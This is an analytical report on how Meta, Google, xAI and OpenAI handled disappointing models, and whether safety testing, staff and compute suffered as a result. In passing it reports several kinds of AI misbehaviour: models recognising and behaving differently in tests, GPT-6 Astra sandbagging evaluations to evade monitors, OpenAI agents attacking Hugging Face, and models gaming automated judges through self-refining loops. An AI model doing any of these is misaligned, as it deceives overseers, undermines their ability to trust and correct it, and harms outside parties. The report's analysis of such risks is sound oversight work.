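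Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model it had examined before. A model may behave better in a test it recognises than it would with real users, which limits how far the results can be trusted. Meta investigated and found that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three measured dangerous capabilities or was decisive for the launch.

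Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help expert groups develop new kinds of biological weapons. It reasoned that the model was available only in Meta's own products and not through an API. However, according to systems-analysis.ru, Meta gave selected partners private API access at launch.

Meta's Chief AI Officer, Wang, and its Director of Alignment and Risk made the key decisions about the model's risk level. Legal, policy and compliance staff took part in the review. But Wang also ran the division that had built the model and was late delivering it. The board that investigated the Columbia accident wanted people with no responsibility for schedule to make technical decisions about safety, and Meta's arrangement falls short of that.

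Meta gave a small share of users early versions of Muse Spark before the general release. It first did a preliminary risk assessment and turned on its chemical and biological safeguards. Meta's framework allows this, but the final assessment came after some members of the public had used the model.

The safety report is also dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch. Meta may have published an earlier version, and the testing described in the report took place before the launch. The gap was longer for Contemplating mode. Meta introduced the mode in April and began a gradual rollout, but systems-analysis.ru dates the mode's separate safety report to 3 June. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that the mode did not move the model into a higher risk category.

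Meta published much more about safety after its disappointments than before them. It adopted a new safety framework and promised to publish reports showing "where our evaluations fell short". The disappointments may have contributed to this change by bringing in new managers. Another likely cause is a California law that took effect in January 2026, which requires large developers to publish information about how they assess catastrophic risks.

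### Three responses from one company

| Model | What Meta wanted | How it fell short | Response | Change relevant to safety | Evidence that the shortfall caused the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | Strong benchmark results, close to OpenAI's | Missed internal expectations | Delays, then release with a flattering score; later, new leaders | No cut documented; test results unpublished | None |
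| Behemoth | A clear gain over earlier models, in line with public claims | Gains too small to convince staff | Repeated delays, apparently cancellation | No public safety results | None; the plan to use it as a teacher came first |
| Avocado | Parity with the leading labs | Between Gemini 2.5 and 3.0 | Delay; talks about licensing Gemini | Closed weights and a detailed report, if it became Muse Spark | None; new managers, commercial plans and a new law may explain both |

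Meta's response to Llama 4 comes closest to the first danger, pressure to release, because the company released models that had reportedly missed its expectations and overstated what they could do. Most of the exaggeration in the drug trials was also about what the drugs could do. Meta held back Behemoth and Avocado instead. Like the mature drug companies, it had other products to sell, which may have made waiting easier.

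In all three cases, the reported reason for delay was capability. Such a delay can still help safety by giving testers more time, but only if the model stops changing early enough. If engineers spend three extra weeks training a model and finish the day before release, testers get three more weeks with earlier versions but only one day with the version customers get. Meta tested versions of Muse Spark at regular intervals and did a final assessment before the general release, but it hasn't disclosed how long that assessment took or whether the delay made it longer.

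## Google and xAI falling behind in 2026

Google, like Meta, gave up on a flagship model that fell short, but it kept rapidly releasing smaller models while it struggled with the large one. Elon Musk's xAI lost most of its founders and announced that it was starting again. Journalists learned much more about Google's training problems than about xAI's, so Google's case is better evidence of how a lab responds to a disappointing run.

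### The end of Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google's Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in November 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook it. Google calls its large models Pro and its small, fast and cheap ones Flash. At its developer conference in May 2026, chief executive Sundar Pichai promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June. Google missed that deadline and another in mid-July, as Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

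Bloomberg, citing ten current and former employees, reported on 16 July that Google's next Gemini Pro was months late because its coding fell short of internal goals. Google had updated the training data in late June to improve coding, but one of the ten found the results disappointing, according to The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*. Google replied that it was "shipping quickly across a wide range of models" and testing the new Pro with partners.

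Coding may not have been the only problem. *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports* (Southern, 2026) describes it as part of the reason for the delay. Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro* mentions government and model testing before release, so safety checks could account for some of the delay.

Google discarded several candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro because they improved too little on Flash, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026). A spokesperson said in August that the model was still in testing, and in early September Google's website still listed it as "coming soon". Google never released it. The company had abandoned its plan to release the model by the end of September, according to a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, *谷歌终于推出旗舰AI模型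 但实战性能却遭员工质疑* (凤凰网, 2026).

Gemini 3.5 Pro is one of the clearest examples of a disappointing model because, according to several reports, it missed Google's own goals. The reports don't establish how many training runs failed, because each discarded candidate could have come from a new pretraining run or from a few more weeks of post-training on the same pretrained model. The difference in cost is large. An analyst quoted in 鲍's *追求"跑分"但"实测"平平，谷歌"新旗舰"Gemini 4被内部员工质疑* estimates that a single frontier run costs up to $400 million.

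### How Flash raised the standard for Pro

Google's progress with Flash, its cheaper model, raised the standard a Pro candidate had to meet. InternetUA's *Google знову відклала Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 37% on DeepSWE, a test in which models change existing software, and that its successor, 3.6 Flash, scored 49%. Suppose a Pro candidate scored 55% in June. It would have led Flash by 18 points then, but by only 6 after Google released 3.6 Flash on 21 July.

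Flash was easier to improve because changing a small model takes less compute, so several teams could try different methods at once. Google also had commercial reasons to work on it. Google was short of chips, and its service for outside developers was processing about 22 billion tokens a minute, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier. On a later version of DeepSWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 both passed about 74% of runs, but the average task cost $2.36 with Flash and $11.84 with Opus. Google might therefore have put a lot of effort into Flash even if Pro had gone well.

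### More staff and chips for coding

Google began moving researchers' time and compute to coding at the start of 2026, according to the Journal. By April it had a special coding team, with co-founder Sergey Brin and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, directly involved. That month, Bloomberg Law's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) described leaders as anxious about falling behind rivals such as Anthropic. Brin urged hundreds of employees at an April meeting to move faster, according to Reuters' *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini*.

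All of this happened before Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its first release date, so the delays can't have caused it. Google was responding to its rivals' success. The late-June change to the training data was a more direct response to a weak model. By mid-July DeepMind also had a new coding team under Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the researchers behind Chinchilla.

An anonymous DeepMind engineer told Nolan that Google usually responds to underperformance with "a huge reorg, a reallocation of compute and priorities". This is one person's generalisation, but it is some evidence for part of the second danger, in which a lab moves resources to rescue a weak model. If Google is short of chips, giving more to coding leaves less for other work. None of these accounts identifies which work lost resources, and none mentions safety research.

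Another engineer said they had worked 60-hour weeks for a long time and that constant crunch leads to burnout. Google told Nolan that competition in AI was fierce, and cited researchers who had publicly said they were enthusiastic about their jobs. Exhausted staff might miss a fault in a model, but the engineer did not mention safety testing, and staff at labs that are ahead may work equally long hours.

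### What three weeks between models leaves for testing

The table shows how quickly Google released its main Flash models. iClarified's *Google Introduces Gemini 3.6 Flash, Flash-Lite, and Flash Cyber* (2026) gives the July date, and the approximate dates follow from the intervals in Shao's article.

| Model | Release date in 2026 | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About 19 May | – |
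| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | 63 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | About 12 August | 22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | 21 |

Google also released a lighter version of Flash and two versions for cybersecurity during this period, so its staff had at least seven models to test in 106 days, as well as the candidates for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

A lab can start testing one model before it has finished testing another, so models released three weeks apart may each have had more than three weeks of testing. If a thorough set of safety tests takes six weeks, a lab that releases a model every three weeks needs to test two at a time, which takes about twice the staff and compute. If the lab only has enough staff and compute to test one at a time, each model gets half the planned testing.

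The lab could instead reuse old test results when a new model differs little from the last one. This is reasonable for a single small change but risky over a long series. If a lab repeats its full tests only when a model scores more than 10 points higher than its predecessor on some dangerous skill, three models in a row could each gain 8 points without triggering the tests. The third would then be 24 points above the last model the lab fully tested. Comparing each new model with the last fully tested one would prevent this.

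The Flash models probably changed too much for their testers to rely on old results. The models' DeepSWE scores rose from 37% in May to about 74% in September, although the two figures come from different versions of the test. Better coding can make a model more useful for hacking.

A series of small releases also has safety advantages. A lab can find a fault in a modest model before building a more powerful one, and Google limited its cybersecurity versions to governments and other selected partners. But three weeks is a short time to learn from one model's users before releasing the next. The pace left Google's testers less room for delay, but it is unclear whether they did less testing, because none of the reports on the Flash series gives the time spent testing each model.

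### Models that refine other models

When Google announced Gemini 3.8 Flash, it credited part of its progress to AI agents working in long-running loops that "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". In May the company had used a simpler loop in which two agents built and played a game, and in August three agents helped train a robotics model. With 3.8 Flash, Google applied the method to Gemini itself.

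AI developers call the full version of this idea recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved system does the same again. Safety researchers worry that capabilities could then grow faster than people can check them. Even a limited loop has a more ordinary risk. If agents keep changing a model to raise its scores from an automated judge, the model may learn to score well without doing the work properly.

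Brin told employees that better coding was a step towards self-improving AI, and Reuters reports that he pushed resources towards it. So a company that was behind put more into a method that could weaken human oversight. But Brin made this argument by April, before Google first missed a date for Gemini 3.5 Pro, and rivals were also using their models to build new ones. Google might therefore have followed the same plan even if the Pro model had succeeded.

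Google later examined some of these risks for its next flagship. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole and concluded that humans remained involved, although parts of the process were becoming automated. That is moderately reassuring about Gemini 4, but it doesn't show how much people supervised the loops behind 3.8 Flash.

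### Hassabis hands over DeepMind

On 5 August Google announced that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, would become its chairman. Kavukcuoglu took over daily management, reporting to Pichai, and a spokesperson told Reuters that he would have the final say on major decisions. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, two of Gemini's original technical leaders, left to start a company.

Google said Hassabis would focus on science and long-term strategy. It didn't attribute the change to late models and said Dean's departure was unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. But Pichai told staff in a memo that "we have to accelerate all this work". A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the company's problems with its models might have sped up the shift of power towards Google's headquarters.

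Falling behind seems more likely to have sped up an existing shift at Google than to have started one. Kavukcuoglu had already run model development for more than a year, and Google had been reducing DeepMind's independence since buying the lab in 2014. The change partly resembles threat rigidity, since control moved up the hierarchy and the company narrowed its attention to Gemini. But Google was also trying new training methods instead of relying only on familiar ones.

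The reorganisation could affect safety research even if nobody intended it to. Reuters reported that teams under some of the departing leaders had been unusually free to do work not directly related to training Gemini, and that Google had not decided what would happen to those teams. Reuters also reported that Google's cloud executives expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease disputes with DeepMind over chips. Safety researchers could have fewer chips if most went to products and Gemini. However, the only teams Reuters described as leaving DeepMind were nontechnical, and none of these accounts reports a cut to safety staff or compute.

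Kavukcuoglu has the final say on major decisions. If those include whether a model is safe to release, the person responsible for late models also has the last word on safety, much as at Meta.

### Departures over the Pentagon contract

In April, Google agreed to let the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June and said the contract had triggered his decision.

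Turner, a safety researcher, left Google in June, the same month Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its first release date, but his stated reason contradicts the idea that he left because the model was disappointing. He might well have left even if Gemini had led every benchmark. London staff began their campaign for a union in May, before the delays. That dispute goes back to February 2025, when Google dropped a public commitment not to build AI for weapons.

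Other departures are harder to explain. In one week in June, Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI and Nobel laureate John Jumper left for Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that people were leaving because rivals offered a lot of money, they were frustrated at being behind, and they wanted shares in companies about to go public. Of these reasons, only the frustration is clearly related to the weak models.

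Some employees interviewed for Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* blamed poor morale on the military contract, while others blamed it on feeling one step behind. They also thought poor morale was contributing to the delays, so weak models may have been both a cause and a result of people leaving.

Google disputes that poor morale weakened its models or that many people left over the contract. It says a smaller share of its AI staff left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of the people it offers AI jobs accept. Those figures make a mass departure less likely, but they don't show whether the safety team shrank.

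### Doubts about Gemini 4

Google had already begun training Gemini 4 by late July, while Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the first Gemini 4 model about ten weeks later, on 30 September. The largest runs usually take longer than that, so training had probably started well before July. Gemini 4 may therefore have competed for chips and staff with attempts to rescue 3.5 Pro, rather than starting after Google decided to drop 3.5 Pro.

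Only Google employees and selected cybersecurity partners could use the model at first. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported that Google planned to widen access after further testing. Google did so on 13 October.

Some employees who had tried the model said it did well on benchmarks but was worse at real work, especially designing website and app interfaces. They also worried that its size would make it expensive to run. *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that two insiders saw signs of "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model for test scores at the expense of usefulness. Google said it was "inaccurate" that the model underperformed at coding.

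Google employees disagreed about Gemini 4. The Star's *Google grapples with employee scepticism about new Gemini 4* (2026) reports that some staff thought the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI were improving faster. Another employee, who was familiar with the model's development, told Bloomberg there was broad agreement that it was at the frontier and denied that it struggled with messy, real-world programming tasks.

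Google's own results support the more favourable view. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that the model ranked first on the Vals Index, which covers work such as finance, law and coding. Google engineers who used it with the company's coding tool submitted over 35% more agent-written code and undid nearly a third fewer changes. The engineers' results come from real work, so they are more direct evidence against the employees' complaint than a benchmark ranking is. But engineers who chose the new model may have been keener or more skilled than the rest, and Google selected which results to publish.

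Gemini 4 may have restored Google's position without meeting all its internal targets, which remain private. Even after missing its dates for 3.5 Pro, Google did not release the model's successor to everyone at once. It still commissioned outside tests of the successor, including for hacking and biological weapons, and published a detailed safety report in October.

### xAI's rebuilding

Musk wrote in March 2026 that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up". His rocket company, SpaceX, had bought xAI the month before. *Elon Musk admits xAI 'wasn't built right' as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that nine of Musk's eleven co-founders had left since 2024 and that about a dozen senior engineers had also left. xAI had reportedly paused Macrohard, a project to build an agent that could do any office job, after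 the project's leader left.

Musk also acknowledged that xAI's model, Grok, was behind in coding. According to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*, this lag was probably the immediate cause of the latest upheaval. Managers from Tesla and SpaceX reportedly came to look for underperformers, while xAI cut staff and hired two people from the coding company Cursor.

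The departures could plausibly have had other causes. Musk described them as part of a planned reorganisation, insiders blamed burnout and his management style, and mergers often lead to job cuts. None of these explanations involves a training run that missed its target, so xAI's case is better evidence about labs that trail their rivals than about labs whose training runs disappoint.

Musk promised Grok 5 for the end of 2025, then for the first quarter of 2026, and xAI missed both dates. The delays may reflect a disappointing training run, but they could also come from a shortage of chips, staff or data. In August 2026, xAI's entry in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis was still Grok 4.5, an intermediate release. That model placed xAI ahead of Google, which ranked eighth among AI labs, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026).

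### Grok's loose content limits

At a staff meeting on 11 February, a month before he announced the rebuilding, Musk divided xAI into four areas: the Grok chatbot, coding, video and Macrohard. He told employees that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). None of the four was dedicated to safety, though a safety team could have worked within one of them. The list also doesn't show whether xAI had cut its safety staff or had employed few to begin with.

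By March, regulators in several countries were examining Grok's image generator, which had minimal safeguards and had made intimate images of people without their consent. The images therefore came before the March rebuilding, though not necessarily before Grok fell behind in coding.

xAI had promoted Grok's looser limits from the start, advertising in 2023 that the chatbot would answer questions other AI systems refused. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X, after a change to its instructions. The next day xAI launched Grok 4, which was among the best models on several benchmarks at the time. xAI was thus willing to accept weak limits when its models were competitive, so a later disappointment is unlikely to be the main reason for them.

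## Staff and computing power for safety work

A lab with a weak model might move people and chips from safety work to fixing the model. Google moved compute to coding in 2026, and Meta reorganised its AI staff in 2025, but neither has published what safety work gained or lost. OpenAI's case is the best documented because the company promised alignment research a specific share of its compute in 2023, and people familiar with the work later described how much the researchers got.

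### The promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team was to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI hoped to solve the core technical problems within four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

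OpenAI promised alignment a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of everything it would later buy, so it could keep the promise and still devote only a tiny share of its compute to alignment by 2027. As a made-up example, suppose it had secured 100 units and planned to give alignment 5 units a year. If the company used 25 units in the first year and tripled its use every year after that, alignment's share would fall from 20% in the first year to 0.7% in the fourth.

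The announcement didn't set a schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said the team never learned whether to expect equal yearly amounts or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. OpenAI also promised the computing power for work on superintelligence alignment and expected many teams to contribute, so it could count work done outside the Superalignment team toward the 20%.

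### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%. Its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused this team's requests. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

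Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then closed the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Sam Altman. Altman soon returned as chief executive, and the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions, but Leike's public statement supports them, so the shortage itself is fairly certain.

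Nobody in Kahn's account blames a disappointing model. OpenAI had scrapped one such model, Arrakis, in 2023, but Orion's weak results came four months after the team closed. According to Trout, AI companies might spend too little on safety research even when their models are doing well, because the research has large upfront costs, rivals benefit from the results, and competition for market share favours other work.

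The promise runs until July 2027. OpenAI published three long posts on safety and research in August and September 2026, and none of them mentions it.

### Safety teams and model results

The table lists changes in safety work alongside each lab's results. It includes some teams that worked on policy or on models' behaviour towards users, because labs don't define "safety" consistently.

| Date | Lab | Safety work | Models at the time | Does the order fit a response to a weak run? |
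|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Closes Superalignment | Arrakis scrapped in 2023; Orion's results still to come | Not for Orion; possible for Arrakis |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | Closes its AGI readiness team | Orion fell short in September | Yes |
| Late 2024 | Anthropic | No reported cut | Claude 3.5 Opus fell short | No cut to explain |
| Spring 2025 | OpenAI | Head of preparedness changes jobs; one committee takes over safety governance | GPT-4.5 released in February | Yes |
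| August 2025 | OpenAI | Moves its Model Behavior team into post-training | GPT-5 released that month | Unclear |
| October 2025 | Meta | Cuts jobs in risk review | Llama 4 and Behemoth had disappointed | Yes |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI | Closes its mission alignment team | A slow stretch in pretraining was ending | Unclear |
| February 2026 | xAI | Names four main work areas, none dedicated to safety | Grok behind in coding | Unclear |
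| July 2026 | OpenAI | Puts safety teams under a research executive | Pretraining improving unusually fast | No |
| August 2026 | Google | No reported cut; future of some research teams undecided | Gemini 3.5 Pro months late | No cut to explain |

The closure of the AGI readiness team has the most suggestive timing. The team advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for very capable AI, and OpenAI closed it a month after finishing Orion's first round of training. But its leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving to work on AI policy elsewhere, and OpenAI moved the team's work to other teams. OpenAI had also founded its mission alignment team in the same month as Orion's weak results. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that this team had seven employees when OpenAI later closed it and moved them elsewhere.

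OpenAI changes its safety teams so often that some changes would follow a weak result by chance. The table lists six changes in the 37 months from July 2023 to August 2026. If changes came at random at that rate, a given six-month period would have about a 62% chance of including at least one. Fortune (2024) reported on an exodus of safety researchers in August 2024, before Orion's results.

Meta's risk reviewers mostly checked products for privacy and similar problems, not models for dangerous abilities. Meta told them that automated checks were replacing manual ones. The cuts to these reviewers came in the same month as the layoffs in Meta's AI division, so the two could have had a common cause, but Meta's explanation doesn't involve Llama 4.

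### OpenAI's reorganisation in a strong year

OpenAI made its largest recent changes to its safety teams while its models were improving quickly. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving, and the safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. This was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Heidecke's interim replacement, Saachi Jain, had already led safety teams at the company, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

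The Financial Times then reported that at the end of July OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to the report, as relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), other teams took over the work and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a share sale. OpenAI denied on 18 August that it had disbanded the team.

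Several other people responsible for safety or ethics left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics; Joshua Achiam, the former mission alignment leader; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. Business executives left too. Axios' sources attributed the wider changes to strategy, including co-founder Greg Brockman's wish to overtake Anthropic among business customers. One source said the changes were meant to clear out underperforming leaders.

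With pretraining going so well, a disappointing run is unlikely to explain these changes. Competition and the planned share sale are more likely causes, and they could also account for some of the earlier changes that followed weak results.

A reorganisation doesn't necessarily reduce safety work, either. In the same summer, OpenAI began using more compute to monitor its models after its agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. Counting only departures and closed teams would miss that increase.

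### How a repair could squeeze safety compute

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute and uses 60 for its main training run, 35 for experiments and 5 for safety (these numbers are invented). The run disappoints, and repairing the model takes 20 more units, which must come from experiments and safety. The table shows three ways to find them.

| Allocation | Main run and repair | Experiments | Safety |
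|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 60 | 35 | 5 |
| Experiments and safety cut in proportion | 80 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| Safety cut first | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Safety protected | 80 | 15 | 5 |

Diverting all of safety's share to the repair would supply only a quarter of what the repair needs. Protecting safety completely would leave experiments with 15 units instead of the 17.5 they would keep under a proportional cut, a fairly small loss of one-seventh for this lab. Managers may still cut safety first, because running fewer experiments soon slows work on the next model, whereas the effects of doing less safety research may not show for years.

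The lab could also rent 20 more units and leave every other team's compute unchanged. Safety's share would then fall from 5% to 4.2%, even though the safety team had kept all its compute. A falling percentage therefore doesn't by itself show that a lab took compute away from safety.

A safety team can also lose compute without any change to its published budget. If the team has 4 guaranteed units and usually gets 1 more on request, a repair that uses all the spare chips will cut its compute by a fifth. The refusal of the Superalignment team's flex requests shows that managers can limit safety compute in this way, but not that they did so because of a repair.

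### When a weak run might help safety

Part of the repair work could itself be safety work, since post-training also teaches a model to behave well. If 6 of the 20 repair units went to that training, total compute for safety would rise from 5 units to 8.5, even after a proportional cut halved the safety team's own allocation to 2.5 units.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *An Alien Mind* that progress in alignment has been closely tied to progress in AI generally. One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and was key to the first AI assistants. Another is checking a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, which reasoning models made possible.

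But Pachocki also warns that a seemingly aligned model can learn to distort its reasoning when training pushes it to achieve very hard objectives. Extra reinforcement learning to improve a model's coding could therefore create problems that safety researchers need more compute to find. Post-training mainly prepares the current model, so it cannot replace research on future systems, such as the Superalignment team's.

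The overlap also makes it hard to count safety staff. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's Model Behavior team, roughly 14 researchers who shaped how its models interact with people, joined the larger Post Training group in August 2025. Outsiders could count this as the loss of a team or as about 14 more people on post-training who care about how models behave, though the researchers may have kept doing the same work under a different manager.

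A cancelled run could also free compute for safety. In the invented example, cancelling the main run would free 60 units. If the lab divided them between experiments and safety in proportion to their existing budgets, the safety budget would rise from 5 to 12.5 units.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure computer systems because early evidence suggested that the models might be dangerously good at hacking. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers a set of reinforcement learning workloads, the chips allocated to Astra fell by 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

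Those percentages imply that for every 100 chips these workloads used before the restriction, Astra's use fell from about 25 to 10 and the other models' rose from about 75 to 87, so total use fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's researchers found other uses for the compute within days. Some of it may have gone to safety research, which the company didn't separate from other work. The compute was also freed by a safety restriction rather than a weak model. Still, the figures suggest that freed compute will go to whichever projects are ready to use it, so a safety team would get much of it only if it had experiments waiting to run.

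### Protecting a safety budget

Despite the 2023 promise, managers could reconsider the team's compute every quarter. A stronger promise would guarantee a fixed number of chip-hours by a fixed date. Someone with no responsibility for products or release dates would have to approve any withdrawal, much as the Columbia investigators wanted independent engineers to control waivers at NASA.

Another method is to make safety compute a condition of running a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI must now monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors (the compute used to run a model rather than change its parameters). This 20% is unrelated to the 2023 promise.

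Under this rule, a repair that used 10 more units of monitored inference would require about 2 more units for monitoring. Safety compute would therefore rise with the amount of monitored inference, and managers couldn't move it elsewhere without breaking the rule. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment work into its new secure systems first, while many other Astra projects remained paused.

These measures followed a safety failure, and no public evidence shows whether OpenAI would keep to them if it badly needed chips to rescue a model. The monitoring rule does not help long-term research. A guaranteed supply of chips is of little use to a team whose researchers have left, so a lab that wanted to protect safety research would also have to protect the researchers' jobs.

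### What labs would have to publish

Companies probably already have some of the necessary records. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how many researchers are on each team and how much compute goes to each activity. It rates both as moderately to highly feasible, since companies keep staff records and are likely to track compute closely to control costs. The paper aims to measure how far AI is automating AI research, so its compute categories include pretraining, post-training, evaluation and experiments, but there is no separate category for safety.

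To show whether weak runs take resources from safety, each lab would have to report its total compute every quarter, with separate chip-hours for safety research, safety testing and monitoring. It would also have to report how much extra compute its safety teams requested and how much they received. Its staff figures would have to distinguish people who left the company from people who changed teams, and show whether those who changed teams still worked on safety. The lab would also have to record its capability target before each run and, if the model missed the target, the date the lab found out.

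Labs have reasons to keep these numbers private. Chan and colleagues consider compute data highly sensitive because it reveals a company's resources and productivity to rivals, and many labs stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024. They suggest that governments collect such data confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Industry totals wouldn't show whether one lab cut its safety resources after a weak run, because growth at another lab could offset the cut. A trusted auditor would need each lab's figures and would have to check that the labs hadn't relabelled ordinary post-training as safety work.

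The auditor could then compare a lab that had a weak run with similar rivals that didn't. Suppose the lab's safety compute fell from 5 units to 2.5 in the next quarter, while the rivals cut theirs from 5 to 4. Pressures across the industry would explain about 1 unit of the fall, and the weak run might explain the other 1.5. A single case could still be a coincidence, especially if the lab had changed its leaders or prepared a share sale in the same quarter. The auditor would need to see the same pattern after several weak runs.

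## Safety testing and reporting before release

Outsiders know more about how labs test their models than about how labs divide their compute, because system cards describe the tests and outside evaluators often publish how long they had to run theirs. Since 2024, these records and several press reports have shown that some tests were hurried and some safety reports were late. Weak training runs don't obviously explain this, since most of the models involved were strong.

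### What careful testing involves

Careful testing has at least five parts, and a lab can weaken each of them without dropping a single test.

| Careful practice | How a lab can weaken it |
|---|---|
| Test the version customers will get | Test an earlier version, then keep training |
| Give outside testers enough time and access | Allow only a few days, or withhold technical details |
| Try hard to draw out the model's full ability | Allow fewer attempts, or use tools built for another model |
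| Decide beforehand which score would be worrying | Choose or change the threshold after seeing the results |
| Publish the results at release | Publish weeks later, or leave out the scores |

A real attacker can keep trying, and the number of attempts a test allows can greatly change its result. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) counted a hacking puzzle as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 12. A lab that allowed one attempt would record 10% instead of 72%, and could still truthfully write that it had used the same puzzles.

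GPT-4.5 solved 53% of the puzzles at high-school level, 16% at university level and 2% at professional level. OpenAI described its results for dangerous abilities as a lower bound, because better prompts, longer attempts or extra training might reveal greater abilities. METR tested GPT-4.5 with supporting software optimised for another model, o1, which may also have lowered its scores.

A model could hide its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when researchers pushed the model to evade their monitors, it could underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI has not reported that Astra does this unprompted, but the finding makes a low score weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

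Old attacks can make a new model look safer than it is, and OpenAI relied mainly on two sets of them to test GPT-4.5. It had generated one set using only o3-mini, which gave acceptable answers to 26% of those attacks, compared with 51% for GPT-4.5 and 50% for GPT-4o. Fresh attacks aimed at GPT-4.5 might have lowered its score in the same way. But deep research scored 67% on the other set, which OpenAI had created for deep research, while GPT-4.5 scored 46%, so the effect probably depends on how testers build the set.

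Labs have some choice in how they apply a threshold because small tests give uncertain results. A model that solves 3 of 20 dangerous tasks scores 15%, but its true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 38%. If the threshold is 20%, the model passes if the lab uses the score and fails if it uses the top of that range. After a disappointing run, a lab that hasn't already decided which to use can easily choose the one that allows a release. It can also remove a danger from the list that triggers safeguards. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI did this with mass manipulation in April 2025.

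### Hurried tests and late reports in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. People familiar with the work later told The Washington Post that OpenAI had squeezed its main tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. OpenAI published the model's system card on 8 August, 87 days after the release.

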